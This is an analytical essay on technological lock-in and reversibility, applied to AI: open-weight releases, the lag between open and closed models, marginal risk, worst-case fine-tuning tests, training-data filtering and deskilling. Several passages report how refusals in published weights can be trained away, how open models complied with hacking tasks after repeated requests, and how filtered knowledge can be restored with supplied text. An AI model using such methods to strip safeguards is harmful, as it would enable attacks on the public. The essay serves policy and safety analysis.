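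Collingridge also listed signs of an inflexible technology, such as long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Choices that make a technology inflexible can even look prudent. In what he called the "hedging circle", planners expect demand for electricity to grow and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers then use more electricity because supply is plentiful, so the forecast turns out to be right and the planners build again.

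In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objected that corrigibility costs money and that Collingridge gave developers no way to decide how much to spend on it. Croy argued that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, let alone the cost of the pollution. He added that mistakes are inevitable but might be rare or trivial, and that when people urgently need something, such as a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible way of getting it. He recommended that developers pursue some corrigible options without insisting that every technology be corrigible.

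Croy is right about the price, but comparing reversal times does not always require a forecast. Someone choosing between a power station that takes ten years to build and one that takes a year can tell which would be slower to replace without knowing what will go wrong with either. They would need to know that to decide how much extra to pay for the quicker one.

### When one technology pulls ahead

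The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model of competing technologies in which entrenchment has an exact threshold. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) introduces the model with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers are divided at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone otherwise, such as a dog running into the road.

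*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents a model in which people arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. *Path Dependence* (Puffert) gives a version with numbers. Half of the people initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later, because its makers learn from experience or because there are more people to share it with. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which people will arrive, so the initial preference of each new arrival is like a coin toss.

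At first, everybody chooses their favourite. Suppose A reaches 80 adopters while B has 59. A newcomer who prefers B would get 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 from B but 8 + 8 = 16 from A, and so chooses A. Everyone after that also chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens whenever either technology leads by more than 20 adopters, because the extra adopters then add more than the 2 a newcomer gains from choosing their favourite.

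Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each adopter. This is a random walk, which takes an average of 21², or 441, steps to get 21 away from its starting point. About one in ten markets locks in before its 115th adopter, and about one in ten takes more than 900.

Someone who knows the payoffs can therefore calculate the threshold before adoption begins, but cannot predict which technology will win or when. Watching the lead improves the forecast. If A is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is (21 + *d*)/42, which is 50% at the start, 74% with a lead of 10 and 98% with a lead of 20.

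These estimates require knowing the payoffs. If each adopter adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 is enough, and reaching it takes an average of 121 adoptions. If each adds 0.05, the lead must be 41, which takes an average of 1,681 adoptions. An observer who couldn't tell these two markets apart wouldn't know which average applied, and the two differ by a factor of about 14.

Crossing the threshold is also not a point of no return for every actor, because a government could pay newcomers who prefer B to keep choosing it. Just after A gets 21 ahead, slightly more than 0.1 per person would be enough, but by the time A is 100 ahead, the payment has to exceed 8. Arthur warned that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing and large ones can drive out the winner, so "timing becomes all-important".

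Some technologies instead become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as its use grows, because the best dam sites are taken first, and other sources then become more attractive. Arthur therefore expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market.

The technology that wins may also be worse for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to all adopters and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at only 4 but gains 0.3. The first person takes A, and so does everybody else. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after as many. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that anyone who owned B could profit by preventing this. On these numbers, the owner would have to pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to choose B, and could recover the money later through higher prices.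 But Puffert points out that this works only if the owner can foresee how much B will improve.

### Keyboards and reactors

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its keys partly to stop the moving parts of an early typewriter from jamming, and the Remington company began producing the machine in 1873. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) estimates that the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. By the mid-1890s QWERTY had effectively become the standard, just as better mechanisms were removing the engineering reason for it.

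David thinks touch typing made the Remington's QWERTY layout hard to replace. When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on that layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Rival manufacturers adopted the layout because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits.

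David cited US Navy experiments with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s as evidence that the world had chosen the wrong keyboard. Retraining typists to use Dvorak's layout supposedly paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found a copy of the Navy report and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists had gone from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak machines, a gain of 75%, while 18 who practised on QWERTY had gained 28%. But the report calculated the two groups' gains differently. For the QWERTY group, it used the average of the first four tests as the starting speed and the average of the last four as the final speed. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the group's measured gain by almost half. According to one expert, Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

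Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a 1950s government trial, in which ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice on Dvorak keyboards, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who were also practising. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, likewise found that QWERTY and its national variants suited their users well.

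Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it is worth, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about independent typing teachers, which was how David explained QWERTY's success. Puffert also cites the design researcher Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) rejected his critics' classification of path dependence because he considered it misleading for policy.

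The argument over the QWERTY keyboard is mostly about whether the original choice was a mistake. For the question of reversibility, the most useful figure is the hundred or so hours each typist needed to regain their original speed after switching layouts. Reversal required that much retraining, which was enough to deter people from switching for a modest gain. Computers now let people change a keyboard's layout for free, but hardly anyone does.

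Nuclear power in the United States is a better example of people committing to a technology before they knew the results. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to cool the core, a design that engineers adapted from submarines. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the design's dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development. By his account, the American government was in a hurry to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, and the experience engineers gained with this design then made it the sensible choice for the next reactor.

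Manufacturers sold 14 nuclear plants to the first buyers at low fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Other utilities took those prices as a guide and ordered plants without fixed prices. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the actual costs of building and running the earliest commercial plants became available only after utilities had ordered most of the plants now in existence. More careful study of those costs would have come too late to affect the orders. Cowan argues that other reactor designs might have turned out better with as much development, but they never got it, so nobody can be sure.

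### Technologies that people did reverse

Against these cases stand several in which governments got rid of something that most people had taken for granted.

| Technology and place | Decision | Completion | Reversal time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1973 | 1996 | 23 years | About $600 million a year for refiners in the mid-1980s |
| CFCs, richer countries | 1987 | 1995 | 8 years | About $235 billion worldwide up to 2060, by a Canadian government estimate of 1997 |
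| Asbestos, Britain | 1985 | 1999 | 14 years, for new uses only | Unknown; much of it is still in buildings |
| Driving on the left, Sweden | 1963 | 1967 | 4 years | 628 million kronor, then about $120 million |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 2002 | 2023 | 21 years | €2.4 billion in compensation, plus the cost of replacing the electricity |

These times run from the first binding decision, and some are much longer if counted from the first credible warning. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that, before the public noticed, nearly everyone would be using the fuel, in cars that could run on nothing else. The companies kept selling it despite this warning. In the following decade, findings by Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, led to what Genus and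 Stirling call an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

The US government finally acted against leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to reduce other kinds of pollution. New cars needed unleaded petrol, and the old ones gradually wore out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Their warning came eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so scientists can sometimes predict a technology's harms before observing them, which Collingridge thought impossible. But CFCs had already been on the market for about four decades. Governments agreed to cut production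 in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the richer countries took eight years to phase CFCs out. The ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not return to its 1980 condition until the 2060s, more than seventy years after the agreement.

People knew early that asbestos was harmful, so it does not fit the dilemma of control very well. A British factory inspector reported on the danger of the dust in 1898, and Britain regulated the dust in factories in 1931, but world production of asbestos kept rising until the late 1970s. Because the diseases take decades to develop, asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year in Britain, long after the country banned it.

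Swedes rejected driving on the right in a 1955 referendum, by 82.9% to 15.5%. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, partly because growing traffic would make it more expensive later. By the time of the switch in September 1967, the country had nearly two million vehicles, more than twice as many as ten years before. Sweden was a real case of Arthur's island example. Paying drivers to switch one at a time would have been dangerous and ineffective, but ordering everyone to switch at five o'clock on a Sunday morning worked.

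The German parliament voted for a gradual exit from nuclear power in 2002, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and returned to an early exit in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. It could reverse course easily because most of the reactors were still running. The last three closed in April 2023, and the exit is becoming hard to reverse as their owners dismantle them. Nobody seems to have identified a moment when Germany became dependent on nuclear power, perhaps because it never supplied much more than a third of the country's electricity.

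### What made reversal possible

All five reversals had some kind of substitute, although it was not always ready when the decision came. A substitute can make a reversal possible and still do serious harm. Chemical companies developed many of the replacements for CFCs under pressure from the coming restrictions, and some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Germany could replace its nuclear power with coal, gas, wind and imports, but burning more coal in the meantime caused deaths from air pollution.

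A technology is also easier to reverse if only a few companies make or operate it. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and four energy companies owned nearly all of Germany's reactors, so governments knew whom to bargain with. But concentrating the losses on a few companies can also make reversal harder, because those companies have a strong reason to organise against it. Manufacturers of asbestos and leaded petrol spent decades defending their products. Concentrated losses probably make a reversal harder to start, but easier to arrange once a government has decided on it.

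Clear evidence of harm was not enough on its own to reverse a technology, nor was it always necessary. Evidence that asbestos was harmful came decades before the bans. Sweden switched to driving on the right mainly for convenience and safety, since its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left.

In each of these cases, somebody could also make a decision that bound everyone at once. Britain's railways show what happens without such an actor. Puffert describes how they kept using small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen had ridiculed the wagons as early as 1915. By one historian's estimate, replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of 24% a year. But no single company found this worthwhile, because many of the wagons belonged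 to the mines, the railways had to carry them or pay compensation, and a railway would save little until most of the old wagons had gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the wagons soon disappeared. By the earlier definition, only the state had a practical way to reverse the choice.

### Using these cases to think about AI

Famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often technologies become irreversible. Economists looking for lock-in picked the QWERTY keyboard because it was striking, and Liebowitz and Margolis complain that proponents of lock-in have few other good examples. Successful reversals, such as Sweden's switch to driving on the right and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, are likewise easier to find than failed attempts. One such failure is the United States' attempt to adopt metric units. It passed a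 law to encourage conversion in 1975, but Americans still mainly use customary units.

Suppose that people come to regret 100 technologies, try to reverse 40 of them and succeed with 10. They succeed in 25% of their attempts and reverse 10% of the technologies they regret, but a book about only the 10 successes would contain neither figure. It would also be hard to tell from that book what caused the successes, because even if all 10 technologies had good substitutes, the 30 that people failed to reverse might have had them too.

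Technologies that lose early leave even less evidence. Arthur compares them to a fossil record, and mentions clocks whose hands went anticlockwise, a convention that died out some time after 1550. Engineers stopped improving steam cars a century ago, so those cars are little evidence of how good steam cars could have become. People who look only at the surviving technologies can easily conclude that the best one won, or that the winner was bound to win.

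AI changes faster than most of these technologies. Companies replace their AI models within months, whereas older cars in the United States took many years to wear out. A particular model could therefore be easier to get rid of. But dependence on AI in general may last much longer than any model, as the history of railways suggests. None of the equipment from the first railways is still in use, but over half of the world's track has the width that George Stephenson took from a tramway for coal carts, because new trains and track had to be compatible with the existing ones. Dependence on an AI supplier could persist in the same way if each new system has to fit the procedures that a company wrote for the last one.

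The number of users can also grow substantially while a government prepares to act. Sweden took four years to organise its switch to driving on the right, and the number of vehicles there had taken about a decade to double. If the number of people using an AI system doubled every six months, it would grow 256-fold in four years, and officials would be carrying out a plan made for far fewer users.

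Some kinds of evidence would not arrive sooner. A disease that takes 30 years to appear still takes 30 years if the product that causes it changes every few months, and by then there may be dozens of versions to investigate. Similarly, buyers of American reactors could not learn what a plant cost until somebody had built one and run it for a while. In Arthur's model, lock-in depends on the number of adoptions, not the number of years. If people adopt a technology one at a time over several decades, they have time to learn from the early users before lock-in, but they have no such time if the same number adopt it in a week.

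## Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights do not get used up or wear out. Anyone who has a copy can make another exact copy and run it for as long as suitable computers exist. By contrast, once American refiners stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, the last of it soon disappeared because drivers burned it. Governments also have no major supplier like DuPont to bargain with, because everyone who downloads the weights can supply them to others.

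### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer that publishes weights usually puts the files on a public website such as Hugging Face. If it changes its mind the next day, it can delete the page, but copies already downloaded will still work. Some people will have passed their copies on, perhaps through a file-sharing network that no company controls. The developer can ask everyone to delete the model, but it does not know everyone who has a copy, and the people it worries about most are the least likely to comply.

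A developer that has published a model's weights cannot repair the copies other people have downloaded. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, and careful users will switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version.

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can train it away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for making refusals harder to remove generally fail within a few hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Further training can also remove these protections unintentionally. When the researchers trained protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, one of the best existing protections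 quickly stopped working.

In practice, open-weight models may refuse few harmful requests to begin with. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more requests. The other, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

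A company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban accounts, quickly add filters or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it gives up all of these powers over every copy. The developer's point of no return is therefore just before publication, or at best a few minutes after.

### Leaks and theft

Developers do not always choose when a model's weights become public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. That July, Meta published the next version for almost anyone to use.

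Meta had meant to limit access to the model, but every approved researcher held a complete copy, so any one of them could leak it through carelessness or defiance. If the researchers had used the model on Meta's computers instead, Meta could have closed the account of anyone who broke the rules.

A company that never intends to publish its model's weights can still pass the same point of no return if poor security lets a spy copy them. The spy then has everything that a published model would provide, and the company may not find out for months. A thief who keeps the model private adds one possible misuser instead of many thousands, but can publish it at any time, and the company can do nothing to prevent that.

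### Irreversible but not necessarily serious

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but so is publishing a poem. To show that a company should keep the weights private, one also has to show that people would do serious harm with them, and arguments about open models often omit this step.

The harm added by a published model can shrink as better open models appear, even though its copies remain just as permanent. OpenAI published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. It scores 140.8 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, while Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6. Someone looking for an open model to misuse in May 2026 would have had little reason to choose gpt-oss.

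In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he thought an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached the same level by that autumn. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he had seen little public evidence of major change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April.

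A rush of newly disclosed software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive overhaul of how the world maintains its software. The disclosures alone do not show how much open models, as opposed to closed ones, contributed to them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment that provides better evidence. When programmers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix can become public before the updated browser reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and for six versions of Firefox it worked out how to attack people who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replied that an attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website. That is true, but criminals have been doing that for decades.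 The experiment shows that a published model can remove one expensive step from an attack, but not how many attacks that step had been preventing.

### Marginal risk

People usually judge how serious a release would be by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps.

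Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model that is good at hacking. The developer first specifies a threat, such as criminals who lock hospitals out of their records and demand money. It then asks how often this already happens and what defences exist, such as backups and software updates. Next it looks for evidence that criminals would carry out more of these attacks with the model, and considers how hard it would be for hospitals to defend against the increase. Finally, it states its assumptions and how unsure it is.

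Kapoor and colleagues compared existing research with these steps and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had looked at different steps. For example, one researcher may show that a model can write a convincing scam email, and another may point out that email filters will catch it, without contradicting each other.

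The US government took a similar approach in July 2024. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting the open models then available and recommended that the government monitor the risks and stay ready to limit access later. This was reasonable given how little evidence there was, but limiting access later works only for models whose weights haven't been published yet.

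### How far open models lag behind

The effect of publishing a model's weights depends largely on how soon people could get the same abilities from another open model. Researchers have measured a similar delay, the time open models take to match the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each major open model on an index of general ability. The most recent figures, from 3 December 2026, put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

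The lag between open and closed models at release has varied widely, with no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of the tasks models can complete. Open models are further behind on hacking. Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

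| Measured by | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, average | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days |

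AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the narrowing might not continue, because closed models had since made some of the largest gains it had ever recorded. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

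All of these figures count from the day the public could first use a closed model. Companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before that. Equally capable models can also differ in cost. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open model that is seven months behind may still attract criminals because it is cheap and nobody monitors how they use it.

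### The argument from the lag

Developers can defend a release by pointing out that somebody else would soon have published an equally good model. If that would have happened in *L* months, and an open model of this kind causes *h* units of harm a month, the release adds

*h* × *L*

units of harm. At 2 units a month, a release adds 6 units if the lag is 3 months and 48 if it is 24.

By this estimate, if Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's weights instead of hosting the model, the extra harm would have lasted for the 64 days until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared and totalled about 4 units. The lag for hacking is six and a half months, which gives 13 units, so the choice of test can triple the result. For a company that already has the best open model, *L* is instead the time until another company publishes one as good. By 3 December, no other company had published a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

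The formula assumes every month is equally harmful, which is often wrong. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with closed models before attackers get an open model that can exploit them. If that work takes six months and ends the harm completely, publishing at once adds at most 12 units, even with a lag of 24 months, because without the release the defenders would have finished long before the open model arrived. The formula can also understate the danger of a short lag. A three-month lag may add little harm from scam emails but still give someone enough time to start an epidemic.

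A more basic objection is that each release shortens the lag used to justify the next one. Other developers can study a published model, build on its weights and train their own models on its answers. Suppose an open model with some dangerous ability would appear in 24 months if nobody published anything new. Eight developers then publish one after another, and each release brings that day forward by 3 months. Each developer adds only 6 units of harm and can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they add 48 units.

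The measurements do not clearly show the general lag shrinking in this way, but the objection does not depend on that. Open models could stay three months behind closed ones indefinitely and still reach the same level of danger three months later. Each release also becomes part of the existing risk against which the next developer measures its own. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), therefore advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of small advances could take open models to a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

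In this example, a developer that holds back alone delays the ability by only three months, so it may well feel that its own point of no return has passed. All eight developers together could still delay it by two years if they agreed to, or if their governments made them.

### Testing the worst case first

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has good reason to find out beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Most earlier safety tests of open models only checked how often the released version refused harmful requests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

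First they trained the model with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. It almost entirely stopped refusing and lost none of its general ability. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology, giving it a web browser, and at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices real help in making known biological weapons. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though not by much. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It could not correct mistakes in laboratory procedures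 as well as experts.

The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Every model, o3 included, failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker might make that many attempts in private, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

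The comparison was biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous than rival open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same dangerous training. But it may also have understated the danger of gpt-oss, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They also left out the danger that a model could help improve AI itself, because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near that level.

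A worst-case estimate made in 2025 also covers only what people could do with 2025 methods. Anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss's weights can apply 2030 methods to them. Such later improvements matter less for a model that is soon overtaken by better ones, and more for a model that already has most of what an attacker needs.

### Leaving knowledge out

If people can train a model's refusals away, a developer might do better never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. Their filter first searched the training documents for suspicious terms, such as the names of pathogens. The strict version discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, used for part of the training, a small AI model read the suspicious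 documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons, but the researchers saw no loss of ability on other subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with other protections.

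However, those attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined could spend far more on computing. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make anything.

The most obvious weakness of filtering is that someone can give the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage that contained the answer. An additional protection that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects prevented this, but no combination of protections withstood further training combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it without the model's help, so the model may add little.

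OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering achieves nothing. The company had roughly halved the amount of biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained on all of it. Filtering may also be less useful against hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that their model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. A developer can hardly filter out persistence, because a useful model needs it.

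### What users gain from permanence

A published model is also permanent for its users. The hospital in the earlier example, which had let its scheduling staff go, would be much safer with its own copy of the weights, since no supplier could withdraw the model, change it or raise its price. According to AISI, people can also run an open model without sending their data to its maker, adapt it to their own work, and do kinds of safety research that require access to the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that openness increases competition and spreads decisions about AI among more people.

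Large companies would never have found it worthwhile to serve some of these users. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

Owning the weights does not make a user fully independent, because the largest open models need more computing power than most organisations own, and someone has to keep paying to train the next version. But if a few companies host every capable model, that could also lead to a point of no return, because those companies could come to control what everyone else depends on. A ban on publishing weights would preserve the ability to switch models off, but very few organisations would have it.

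### Releasing in stages

Staged release delays the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse before each new release. A developer today can let a few testers use a model on the developer's own computers, then open access to the public, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Until the weights are published, the developer can still withdraw the model.

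In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would release the weights at the end of the month. That leaves outsiders little time to test a model before its weights are public. A longer wait would reveal more, but it keeps the model's capabilities out of other people's hands only until a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model. A company that wants six months of evidence will get only three if a rival is three months behind. Hosted use is also an imperfect guide to how people will use the weights, since those who plan to do harm may prefer to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

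Governments face the same problem when the competitor is in another country. GLM-5.2 appeared in June while the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's closed models safely (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). In July the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, although Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) noted that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had decided against a ban. American officials have also discussed a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose their use of Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). A disclosure rule could influence large firms, but it would not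 affect a criminal with a copy on a private computer.

The most capable open models are Chinese, and China can act before its companies publish them. A Chinese rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights could therefore lengthen the lag far more than a US ban.

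## Losing the human skills needed to go back

Even a hospital with its own copy of a model's weights needs people who can do the work without the model, in case it performs badly. Deskilling, the loss of a human ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task, can therefore make an otherwise reversible decision hard to undo.

Reversal can take much longer as skilled people become scarce, because those who remain have to train everyone else. Suppose a hospital needs 16 trained schedulers, and each can train one newcomer in six months, so their number can double every six months. The hospital can get back to 16 in six months if eight remain, but needs two years if only one does. If it can manage without a full staff for only a year, it passes its point of no return when fewer than four remain.

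The missing schedulers in this example have left the hospital. It is harder to tell whether people who stay in their jobs lose a skill because they use AI, and harder still to tell whether they regain it.

### Students and short experiments

In an experiment published in 2025 by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. After four 90-minute sessions with unrestricted access, students scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam without AI, according to *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). Another group used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers. Park and colleagues write that the tutoring version eliminated the loss, while *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the harm as largely mitigated.

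These students were still learning, so the result mostly shows that they failed to gain a skill, not that they lost one. That can still make AI hard to give up. A profession whose trainees learn less will seem healthy until its older members retire.

Much shorter use can also reduce how well people perform without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 585 adults a series of fraction problems. About half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these, and the control group solved 77%. The gap was wider in an earlier experiment (57% against 74%), but its rules for excluding people may have left weaker participants in the AI group.

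Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect how much they cared. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and in the earlier experiment the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have done worse partly because they had become less patient.

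Not every experiment finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had worked with AI did no worse immediately after losing it, and those with less education did slightly better. None of these experiments can show whether an effect lasts, because the researchers tested people minutes after taking the AI away. Rani and colleagues did follow people for several weeks, and found that participants' accuracy just after using AI declined. However, their study had no comparison group working without AI over the same period, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out.

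### Endoscopists and pilots

The best evidence on whether people lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

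One study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decrease. It also notes that the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

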